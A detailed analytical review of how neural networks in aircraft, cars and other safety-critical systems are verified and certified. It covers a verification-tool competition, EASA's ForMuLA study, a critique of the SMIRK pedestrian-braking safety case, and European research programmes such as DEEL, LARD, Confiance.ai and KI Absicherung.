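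The small-picture benchmark is harder although its networks are much smaller. RWTH Aachen chose its 60 queries to include many difficult ones, so the 22 failures exaggerate the problem. On the full set of 60,000 queries, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% when it had 1,000 seconds for each. A bigger obstacle may be the accuracy that networks lose when they are trained to be verifiable. One of these networks sorts pictures into ten classes and is right 84% of the time, while ordinarily trained networks score well above 90%. The tool could prove for only 66% of the pictures that the answer is right and stays right when every colour value may change by up to two steps out of 255. A similar network was right 57% of the time, and its answers were proved right for 35% of the pictures when changes of up to eight steps were allowed.

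The traffic-sign result is the most sobering for carmakers. No tool proved any of the 45 queries, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36. A production network might do better, because some queries allowed changes of up to 15 brightness steps and the tested networks used a simplified arithmetic meant for small computers. The tools were still useful for finding faults.

Industry has little part in choosing the benchmarks. Of the 23 whose proposers describe them, only one comes from a company, Collins Aerospace. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven and made some of them harder by removing the queries that a simple version of its own method could solve, but a carmaker would probably have proposed different benchmarks.

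An assessor would also have to trust the tool. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Most of the errors came from one unfinished tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples, and they are hard to notice. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof would rarely be caught. ACT may have been better than the other tools, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

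The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Verification tools are evidently becoming easier to write, so being able to check their results matters more. The organisers eventually aim to require a written proof that a separate program can check. An assessor would then need to trust only the checking program, which could be much simpler than the verification tool.

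Rounding is a further difficulty, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds at every step. Rounding may put an output very close to the limit on the wrong side of it, and the result can depend on which software runs the network. The competition's rules fix the software version to make such cases repeatable. In a product, engineers would need to leave a margin or verify the arithmetic of the actual chip.

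### The trial with a regulator

Besides submitting a benchmark, Collins Aerospace worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a study called Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. The study examined a network that uses sensor readings taken over time to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate.

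Collins gave the competition three networks that estimate remaining life from readings, along with properties that illustrate what industry needs to verify. Stability properties require the estimate to stay within stated limits when up to 16 of the readings change by up to 40%. Other properties concern the direction in which the estimate moves; for example, the predicted life should not get longer when readings shift towards more wear. The rest require the estimate to fall in an expected range for given ranges of readings. Seven tools solved all 62 queries in 2026.

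These questions are better than asking whether a network's output for a photograph stays the same after a change of two brightness steps, because a maintenance engineer can explain why each one matters. Vidot and colleagues also see formal verification as a way to check a network for unintended behaviour that traceability cannot rule out.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the study, concludes that formal methods can help show that a network is stable, robust and behaves as intended, all of which are objectives in the agency's guidance on machine learning. It also concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger problems. The study recommends no particular method or tool. EASA planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning that it had launched in 2022. Slides from the same year as the summary (Cofer, 2023) list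 more ambitious goals for Collins, including proposing formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" and positioning the company as a technology leader.

A regulator's interest matters a lot, and ForMuLA is the closest this research has come to a regulator. But the trial was an easy case, because the network is small and people have time to notice a mistake made on the ground. Success with a maintenance estimate gives an assessor little evidence about a network that brakes a car. The industry's planned standard for machine learning will affect whether such proofs count as evidence. Practitioners may also need persuading, since those in the 2017 Swedish survey found simulated tests more promising.

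### Can anyone verify a network that sees?

Participants in the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar generally agreed, according to Troubitsyna and colleagues, that formal methods are poorly suited to problems with very many dimensions and that formal modelling of neural networks is unlikely to become feasible. They expected more from verifying the components that plan a vehicle's path and make its decisions, where experiments had already succeeded.

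As far as scale is concerned, the doubt now looks too strong, because tools have proved properties of VGG-16 in which all 150,528 numbers in an input photograph may vary. The seminar's other argument has held up better. Safety requirements refer to things such as pedestrians, while a network receives pixels, and nobody knows how to translate one into the other. Engineers cannot write down the set of all photographs of a pedestrian at dusk, so researchers instead prove properties of sets they can define, such as all photographs within two brightness steps of a given one.

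One way around this is to generate the images with a second network. In a benchmark from Stony Brook University, a generator network takes the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A perception network then estimates the distance from that image. A verification tool treats the two networks as one, with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving eight and finding counterexamples for twelve.

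That is much nearer to a requirement a safety engineer would write. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If it never learned to produce low sun on a wet road, the proof does not apply to those conditions, and someone has to show by testing that the generator is realistic.

Other researchers describe camera movement directly. In the MetaRoom benchmark, verification tools check whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves, and they settled 99 of the 100 queries. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera on a truck vibrates.

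The case for verification is stronger for networks that do not process images. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries about the stability of a controller for a small drone and all 50 about adaptive cruise control. The electricity-grid benchmark shows that tools can also handle networks that stand in for a slower calculation. The tools check whether the network's solution breaks the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on how likely an ACAS Xu network is to give an unsafe output. These bounds are closer than a yes-or-no answer to the failure rates that safety engineers use, provided that the frequency of each input is known.

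For networks that process images, the Dagstuhl participants preferred to verify the components around the network rather than the network itself. They suggested formal models of runtime monitors and of "safety wrappers", ordinary software that limits what a network can make the vehicle do. For example, a wrapper might block hard braking unless the radar also reports an object within 50 metres. Engineers can prove that this rule holds for every possible output of the network, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network works. The rule reduces the risk of unwanted braking but doesn't help when the camera network misses a pedestrian, since there is then no braking request to check. A second wrapper could brake on the radar's report alone, but it would be only as reliable as the radar.

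## Can a joint team produce a complete safety case?

Proofs and test results become safety evidence only when someone connects them to a hazard. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) made this connection for SMIRK, a system that brakes hard when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. They believe they produced the first complete and fully open safety case for a machine learning component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

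The project was the third in the SMILE series, which began with the workshops and the 2017 survey. It lasted two years and brought together RISE, Lund University and the engineering firms Semcon, Infotiv, QRTech and Combitech. Public funders and industry each paid half. The team presents the project as a response to Tambon and colleagues' call for closer collaboration on certification.

### An almost empty road

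The team chose an easy operational design domain so that it could finish every part of the case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight and with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a steady speed below 15 km/h.

A radar tracks objects ahead, and software calculates how soon the car would hit them. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. (At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements.) If the network finds one, a runtime monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only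 if both checks pass, and always at full power.

### Six stages and 34 artefacts

The team followed a University of York method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. The stages involve 34 artefacts, including documents, datasets, test results and the trained model. Six are templates for parts of the safety argument, and another six are the completed versions.

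| Stage | Artefacts | What the SMIRK team produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | 7 | A description of the system and its operational design domain, and two hazards |
| 2. Safety requirements | 4 | Two safety requirements, refined into six on performance and four on robustness |
| 3. Data | 9 | 20 data requirements and three separate datasets |
| 4. Training | 5 | The trained network, a log of design decisions, and results on 139,526 test images |
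| 5. Verification | 4 | Results on 208,884 images that played no part in development |
| 6. Deployment | 5 | Results from 38 simulated driving scenarios, and a log of known errors |

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements for the whole vehicle are correct. The SMIRK team derived those requirements using ISO 21448, then a draft, which covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. York has separate guidance for whole systems, which Lloyd's Register Foundation describes as sitting above AMLAS.

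### From ghost braking to a test result

SMIRK's two hazards are missing a pedestrian and braking when it should not, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake. A driver can do nothing about sudden full braking, and the car behind may not stop in time. An earlier paper on SMIRK, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), therefore treats ghost braking as the main hazard.

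That judgement is open to question, because emergency braking is meant for moments when the driver has not reacted. The judgement holds only if drivers stay as attentive with SMIRK as they would without it. Hawkins and colleagues warn developers to account for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

In the second stage, the team wrote a top-level requirement that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The words "only if" rule out ghost braking. The team derived a requirement from this condition to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data, and then set a limit of one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

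In the third stage, the team produced images to test this. The simulator had eight suitable human figures, and the team scripted 616 walks or runs for each, varying speed, angle and distance. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented all objects other than pedestrians, with 20 scenarios each. The developers trained the network on the cylinder and three adults, and tested it on the sphere, the cone and two other adults. The verification set contained the cube, the pyramid, a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. No figure or shape appeared in more than one set.

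For the fourth stage, the developers trained YOLOv5s, a freely available object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. It gives each detection a confidence score, and they set the threshold at 0.448 to keep false positives within the limit on held-back development images. On the internal test set, it produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images, nearly all of them cones and spheres. That is 0.42%, about four times the limit. This rate understates the problem because only about 4,100 of the images had no pedestrian in them, and the detector mistook a shape for a person in roughly one in ten of those.

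The remedy was the runtime monitor, an autoencoder made of two networks. The first compresses an image to 1,024 numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the image from them. The team trained both on the development images, so they should rebuild familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. If the error exceeds a set threshold, SMIRK ignores the detection and leaves the driver in control. Using the whole camera image did not work because a cone fills so little of it, so the team used only the area around the detected object. The monitor does not check objects closer than 10 metres, where it proved unreliable, and once it rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object permanently.

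The monitor cut false positives on the internal test set from 444 to 13, well within the limit. In the fifth stage, engineers from Infotiv who had not helped to develop the network ran the same test on the verification set, and false positives fell from 330 to 23. In the sixth stage, the complete system ran through 13 simulated scenarios with a shape in the car's path and never braked. The team has published the code, the documents and 185 gigabytes of data, so anyone can retrace these steps.

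### The road worker

The monitor reduces ghost braking by making SMIRK brake less readily, so SMIRK also misses more people. The table shows the effect on the verification set.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
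| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the other two performance requirements. Its estimates of a pedestrian's position were off by at most 13 centimetres, well within the limit of 50, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed.

The team concluded that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. SMIRK may therefore do worse in at most 1% of sequences, but the team tested against a limit of 3% and did not explain the difference. SMIRK's result was 2.3%, which fails the requirement as written, although the detector alone would have passed.

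A bigger problem is that SMIRK meets the 7% limit on misses only on average. The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the road worker. The three human figures appear in almost equal numbers of images, so SMIRK must have missed 8% to 9% of the road worker images within 50 metres. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance.

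Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK stays within its limits for them, but they do not discuss the road worker. The monitor was trained on three adults in casual and business clothes, so a road worker probably differed from its training data. Because SMIRK never rechecks a rejected object, one mistaken rejection could stop it from braking for that person at all. It braked in all four simulated scenarios with the road worker, but that is too few to be reassuring.

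An outsider can find these problems only because the team published its results for each group, and a company that reported only the averages would have looked safer.

### What the team learned about its own measurements

The team spent a lot of time agreeing on what its test results meant. An object detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and testers compare that box with the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The team counted a detection as correct if this ratio was at least 0.5. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels tall and the detector's box covers only the top 45 rows. The ratio is 0.45, so the detection counts as a false positive even though the detector found a real person.

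A detected pedestrian counts as a false positive if the bounding box fits badly, which newcomers to the project found baffling. The false positive count is therefore a poor measure of ghost braking. All 13 false positives left on the internal test set were pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, and braking for them would have been right.

Even the detection rate in the first row of the table is misleading. The team divided the number of detected pedestrians by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. SMIRK with its monitor detected the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that contain one. This mistake makes SMIRK look worse than it is, but an assessor who found it would want to recheck everything else.

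Another lesson concerns the score used to choose which version of a network to keep. By default, YOLOv5 gives 10% of the weight to average precision at the 0.5 threshold, which combines how many pedestrians the network finds with how few false boxes it draws. The other 90% goes to the average over increasingly strict thresholds, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. If one version scores 0.99 at the 0.5 threshold and 0.70 on the stricter average, and another scores 0.97 and 0.80, YOLOv5 would by default keep the second, although the first is better at finding people. The SMIRK team used only the 0.5 threshold because it was easier to explain in a safety case. Neither score would show that a network does worse on children, so the team recommends that everyone in a project agree on such trade-offs in advance.

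The third lesson is that synthetic data contains only what somebody puts in it. A simulator can easily produce thousands of pedestrians, but real footage would also include road signs, shadows, animals and litter, from which a network learns what is not a pedestrian. In SMIRK's images, almost nothing varied except the clouds. Only 0.23% of the development images showed a cylinder, but without them the network could not learn to tell people from plain shapes. The team still does not know how to specify what such negative examples should contain.

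### Why 93%?

An assessor would also ask why detecting 93% of pedestrians is enough. The SMIRK team took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues use it to illustrate a performance requirement. The team then checked that the figure was achievable and that the system worked in simulation. Pai, by contrast, derived the limit for the taxiing aircraft from the severity of a failure.

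The team adapted most of its other requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, had already pointed out in *The missing link* (2021) that this study offers no general way to derive a requirement on the detector from one on the vehicle. They proposed a template for that step. It starts with a limit on how often mistaken perception may cause a crash and divides that limit among dangerous patterns of mistakes. For example, a car waiting to turn left might fail to see an oncoming car in several consecutive images. Engineers then set limits on how often that situation arises and how often the detector makes that series of mistakes, and testers can check the detector against the second limit.

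Even a rough calculation of this kind would have helped with SMIRK. The camera takes ten images a second, so an object in the car's path can appear in about 40 images in the four seconds before the car would reach it. If each image had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the brakes, SMIRK would brake for about one such object in 25. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often cars meet such objects and how closely other cars follow behind, and the safety case contains neither figure.

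### Is SMIRK safe?

The paper's title claims more than the evidence supports, even for an empty road. The main test of the whole system used 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25. If the scenarios had been a random sample, 25 successes would show only that SMIRK fails in fewer than about 12% of cases, by the rule of three. The team successfully repeated the tests with small random changes, which at best halves that figure.

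The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. Both count as passes, because the requirement is only that SMIRK starts to brake. In one, the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car barely slowed from 16 metres per second (58 km/h). A car braking fully from that speed on dry asphalt can usually stop within 20 metres, so an assessor would want to know why this one hardly slowed.

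A real road would add night, rain, other traffic, and groups of people. It would also add people who have fallen over, whereas SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians. The simulator is another source of doubt, because the team found in earlier work that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators. The team also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, much simpler one. It acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

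Nobody outside the project has assessed the safety case as a certification body would. Infotiv's engineers were independent of the developers but belonged to the same consortium. Representatives of the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification. Three of the paper's authors, including one from Semcon, which led the network's development, decided that SMIRK had passed the final tests of its two main safety requirements. York's researchers gave the team a workshop on AMLAS. The journal's referees were the only outside reviewers, and they evidently missed the switch from 1% to 3%.

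The team hoped that others would extend SMIRK to harder conditions, move it to other simulators or use it to compare testing methods. So far there is more evidence of citation than of reuse. *PCICF* (2025), which presents a method for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites both the safety case and a companion paper on the software. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists SMIRK among earlier assurance work, but says a safety case for a different vehicle is closer to its own approach.

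### What the partners would not sign

SMIRK also provides better evidence about liability than the passing remarks at Dagstuhl. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were responsible for the system's safety. The team writes that legal discussions can stop a research project completely. To avoid this, the team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what and added disclaimers that put all the risk on the user.

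The team admits that this weakens the work. A safety case depends on knowing who made each judgement and whether they were competent to do so, and that record is incomplete here. Companies that were this nervous about a simulated car on an empty road are unlikely to publish a safety case for a real car through a similar project.

The team also struggled to find a permanent host for the dataset. No partner volunteered, because the host would have to keep paying for storage after the project's funding ended. After long negotiations, the non-profit AI Sweden agreed to host it.

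### Patients, wildfires and a revised method

Other teams have used AMLAS closer to real operation. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases, including the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. Another team completed all six stages for a system that warns of wildfires. Its two hazards, a missed emergency and a false alarm, were much the same as SMIRK's. The space company Craft Prospect reports, in a testimonial on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, that it applied the method to a simulated wildfire-monitoring mission and now uses it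 in other work.

The most informative case is a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and already in clinical use. Once it was in use, the team discovered that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had foreseen this hazard, and the team had to go back to the hazard analysis at the start of AMLAS. A simulator could hardly have revealed the hazard, since it contains only the situations its users have thought of.

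The 2025 version of AMLAS gives more attention to what happens after development. Its last stage now requires developers to record their assumptions about the hardware, software and operating conditions, check them on the actual equipment, and keep monitoring them in use. This brings the number of artefacts to 36. England's NHS Digital has also published a supplement, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, for people who apply the method to medical systems.

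York researchers have extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error rather than from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. Its example, like SMIRK, is a simulated vehicle, which must reach a destination without hitting an obstacle.

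None of these revisions settles how to choose a limit such as SMIRK's 93%. Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics among the open questions, and their worked example shows why. They require a car to detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, then convert this into a minimum average precision of 0.90. They explain what a developer should consider at each step, including how many signs a car passes and its stopping distance, but do not show the calculation behind either number.

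## What have the large joint research programmes delivered?

A small team developed SMIRK. Governments have also helped fund much larger programmes, in which dozens of companies, universities and research institutes work on shared problems for several years. The three programmes in the table had budgets totalling about €116 million.

| | DEEL | Confiance.ai | KI Absicherung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | France and Quebec | France | Germany |
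| Dates | 2018–2023, with a second phase from 2024 | 2021 to September 2024 | July 2019 to June 2022 |
| Budget | €30 million (first phase) | €45 million | €41 million, of which €19.2 million was public money |
| Partners | 27, including 15 from industry | 42, including 25 from industry | 24, led by Volkswagen |
| Test problems | Runway detection, among others | About a dozen, from weld inspection to automatic landing | Pedestrian detection |
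| What remains | A public dataset, software libraries and a team | Guidelines and tools, which a new association maintains | A method for safety arguments |

Most of these figures come from the participants. The source for DEEL is IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute in Toulouse; for Confiance.ai's partners, the French institute CEA-List; and for KI Absicherung, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The trade publication ActuIA reported Confiance.ai's budget. Similar programmes include SAFEXPLAIN, funded by the European Union; safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless trains; TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on autonomous road vehicles; and Assured Autonomy, run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

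### Software from DEEL

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) puts researchers and engineers from its partner companies in the same building. The companies supply problems, the researchers publish on them, and the results go back to the companies. IRT Saint Exupéry reports more than 80 publications from the first phase, eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners.

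Anyone can download most of the libraries. One of them, Puncc, attaches a margin of error to a network's predictions. Suppose a network estimates where a runway's edge is, and engineers measure its error on 999 images left out of training. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the 900th as the margin. On new images of the same kind, the true edge will lie within that margin of the estimate at least 90% of the time, whatever the network's design. But the 90% is an average over all images, so most of the failures could occur in fog.

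Another library, Deel-Lip, builds networks whose outputs can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. Suppose that no label's score can change by more than the input does, and that "runway" leads the next label by two points. If the image changes by less than one, each score also moves by less than one, so "runway" stays ahead. This guarantee comes from how the network is built, so engineers do not need the long search that a verification tool runs. However, it covers only small changes to a particular picture, as do most of the image benchmarks in the verification competition.

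### A runway dataset made from Google Earth

DEEL's best-documented product is a dataset of images of runways as seen from a landing aircraft. Airliners can already land automatically, but *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) says the existing method is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle. A camera that finds the runway could help, especially if airlines one day fly with a single pilot. Ducoffe and colleagues knew only of private companies working on this with deep learning. One of them, Daedalean, had published reports with the aviation authorities but had not disclosed its networks or training data.

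LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) was meant to provide images that others could use. The team first defined the positions a landing aircraft may be in: up to three nautical miles from the runway, up to 4 degrees to either side of the centreline, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. They also limited how far the aircraft may tilt or turn. Software then picked positions within these limits, and Google Earth Studio, an animation tool based on satellite pictures, produced the view from each one. Each runway's four corners had to be marked on the map only once, because their place in every image can be calculated by geometry.

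The training set had 14,433 images of 32 runways. The test set had 2,221 synthetic images of other runways and 103 real photographs. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Airbus, yet the real photographs came from landing videos on the web, which the team had permission to use. So even with a manufacturer on the team, outsiders did not get its flight data. By the rule of three, a network that found the runway in all 103 photographs could still miss up to about 3% of runways. The dataset now has more than 1,800 real pictures, which would lower that figure to about 0.2% if the pictures were independent, but they are not, because many are frames from the same few videos.

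LARD's numerical limits are probably more useful to a safety engineer than its images, because a developer can use them to check whether a set of images covers every part of the approach. Nobody can do that with a description like "urban roads in daylight". However, the limits define where the aircraft may be and barely restrict how a runway may look. The first version included only clear daylight and situations with a single runway to find. The restriction to clear weather is partly justified, since Ducoffe and colleagues note that most accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather.

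Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues published a second version, *LARD 2.0*, in March 2026. They acknowledge that the original limits allowed unrealistic landings, and that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. They tightened some of the limits and produced about 110,000 images of 260 airports, using three sources of satellite pictures and two flight simulators. Runway positions differed by several metres between sources, enough to ruin the labels, so the team had to locate the runway corners separately in each.

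To test how well a network performs on images from a source it was not trained on, the team trained eleven networks of the same design on different combinations of five artificial image sources. The network trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and badly on all the others, while the one trained on all five sources performed best on average. Training on five artificial sources is safer than training on one, but these results do not show how well a network performs on images from a real camera.

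Another experiment tested detection at the edge of the operational design domain. An aircraft at a large airport may see several runways but be in a position to land on only one. The team trained one network to detect only runways for which the aircraft was within the domain's limits, and another to also detect runways for which it was somewhat outside them. Of 8,178 such borderline runways, the first network found 4,632 and the second 7,808. On the original task, however, the second network's average precision fell from 0.97 to 0.87, because every borderline runway it reported counted as a mistake.

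Bougacha and colleagues therefore propose a more lenient score. Once a network's results are known, the score includes only the borderline runways that give the network the highest score. That makes it easier to compare networks that treat borderline runways differently. An assessor could not rely on it, because the system has to decide in flight whether it may use a runway, and this score does not penalise mistakes in that decision.

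Other researchers have used LARD to design runway detectors, study explanations and calculate margins of error. One group used it to show how to turn requirements on a system into requirements on its images. LARD has had far more reuse than SMIRK. The team plans to add night, cloud and different seasons, which the two flight simulators can produce.

### Weld seams and gas bottles

Confiance.ai, led by the French research institute IRT SystemX, worked on many problems at once. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists the programme's thirteen founders, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. Companies contributed problems from their own business, and the partners tested the programme's methods on these problems directly within the companies' engineering systems. This let companies from different industries share what they learned about a method without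 necessarily exchanging the data behind it.

Renault had a system that checked the welds on vehicle frames. It worked in principle, but quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where a person did the checking, especially for critical welds. The partners evaluated how robust the system was, whether it could explain its results and how to monitor it. According to IRT SystemX, this was the first time anyone had evaluated the method from start to finish. The problem was a good choice because the whole field struggles to get the people responsible to trust a working network.

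Air Liquide wanted to count gas bottles from camera images, even at night or in rain and snow. Its engineers used generative AI to remove droplets and snowflakes from the images and turn night into day, so the existing network could count the bottles without further training. IRT SystemX reports a precision above 98%. If "precision" has its usual technical meaning, more than 98% of the bottles the system reported were real, but the figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

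A miscounted bottle costs money, but someone can recount. A carmaker could not simply copy the idea of converting night scenes to day, because the software might also erase a person in dark clothes. Starting with low-risk problems like bottle counting is still sensible, as the Dagstuhl participants suggested. The programme also included harder cases, such as detecting objects for automated driving, and it used assurance cases to explain why a system has the properties its developers expect.

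CEA-List counts 120 published documents and more than 60 software components. The programme developed about half of the components itself, and the rest were tools that the partners had evaluated and made accessible. This work on tools may be among the most useful things a joint programme can do, because it gives practitioners some of the guidance they asked for.

### An argument for detecting pedestrians

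KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") came from the German carmakers' association, the VDA. The project's members included Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel. It aimed to build a verifiable chain of arguments for the safety of AI in highly automated vehicles, using pedestrian detection as the example. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) summarises the method as finding the network's insufficiencies, making them measurable and then mitigating them. Burton also calls such weaknesses "insufficiencies".

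For example, suppose a network misses 2% of pedestrians in full view but 30% of those half hidden by parked cars, and that one pedestrian in ten is half hidden. Overall, it misses 4.8%, and an engineer who sees only that figure does not know what to fix. A team that measures the two groups separately can see the problem and add training images of half-hidden people. If this cuts the miss rate for that group to 12%, the overall rate falls to 3%.

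Developers then have to account for the 12% in the safety argument. Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute that took part, explains that when a network cannot fully meet its safety requirements at all times, developers have to disclose the remaining risks and include them in the argument. They might argue, for example, that the car slows down next to parked vehicles. This is more honest than claiming that a network meets a requirement on average, as the SMIRK team did with the road worker.

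The method's first step is weak because nobody can show that a list of insufficiencies is complete. For example, a team can measure the effect of parked cars only if someone has thought to consider them. The three steps also don't specify how small a remaining weakness must be, such as whether 5% is acceptable if 12% is too high. Someone has to derive that limit from the harm a miss could cause, as Pai did for the airport signs.

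The consortium's main claim is that it created an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence. Such a consensus is useful because suppliers and carmakers can then expect the same kind of evidence from each other. But it does not amount to approval, since the companies that agreed on the method are also the ones that would have to satisfy it, and a regulator can ask for more. One of the five subprojects was meant to reach a common understanding with standards bodies and certification authorities. The consortium also planned to take its results to ASAM, which standardises data formats for vehicle development, and to the committee then drafting ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles.

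German researchers have since returned to pedestrian detection. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a project that develops a safety argument for a pedestrian detection function in three increasingly complex use cases, using real and synthetic data. It lists the limited traceability of AI decisions and the link to established safety standards among the problems the project still has to solve. KI Absicherung had worked on much the same problems with €41 million, but evidently did not fully solve them.

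### The research centre that Germany did not get

Some people close to KI Absicherung already thought that projects of this kind were not enough. In December 2021, six months before the project ended, researchers and companies (Bosch, SAP, Siemens, Trumpf, Volkswagen and the car-parts maker ZF) asked the German research ministry to support a joint national research centre. SafeTRANS, a German network that plans research on transport safety, published a slightly modified version of the proposal in 2023 as its *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications*. One of Volkswagen's two contributors, Fabian Hüger, also co-wrote the paper on KI Absicherung's method.

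The proposal acknowledges the car industry's publicly funded projects on safety arguments, but says the underlying research problems need a concerted effort, for which the federal government had no suitable form of funding. It sorts these problems into eight groups of roughly five to ten each. Companies would choose the applications, which would be used to decide which problems to tackle first and to judge the results.

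Several of the problems are well chosen. One is how to tell which details a dataset must record. If people are labelled only as "pedestrian", a car's software may predict that a child will watch the traffic as an adult would. Another is that research on robustness to small changes in an image, according to SafeTRANS, studies changes that have little to do with real applications and uses methods that largely ignore how much more dangerous some mistakes are than others. The group was asking for money, so it had a reason to stress how much remained unsolved, though its industrial members had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of technology they hoped to sell.

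SafeTRANS published the roadmap in December 2023, two years after the ministry received the original. The published version still referred to a planned centre, and there is no sign that the centre has opened.

### Who has checked the results?

Nearly everything known about these programmes' success comes from the people who ran them. Even simple figures vary between sources. IRT Saint Exupéry gives DEEL's budget as €30 million, while ActuIA reported "more than 15 million". Sources put the number of Confiance.ai's components at either more than 60 or more than 100, presumably because they define a component differently.

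The one outside assessment is a French audit, the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which covers Confiance.ai in a few lines. The government had chosen the certification of AI systems as one of two "grand challenges" in 2018, and Confiance.ai was the best-known result. The auditors found that the challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that officials then tracked the money and the results incompletely. They noted that the programme's software components varied in maturity, and that nobody had evaluated the strategy's support for businesses as thoroughly as its support for research.

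DEEL belongs to ANITI, one of four AI institutes that the auditors evaluated as a group. They credited the institutes with bringing researchers and companies together, but thought the four-year funding period was too short. We can infer little about DEEL itself from these group-level findings.

The audit gives one measured rate of adoption, but for a different French scheme, "Challenges IA", in which companies and public bodies asked developers to solve a particular problem with AI. A government evaluation found that the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. The reason given was that nobody had rigorously evaluated whether the solutions were robust enough for their intended use. This is a good argument for Confiance.ai, whose methods are meant to provide that kind of evaluation.

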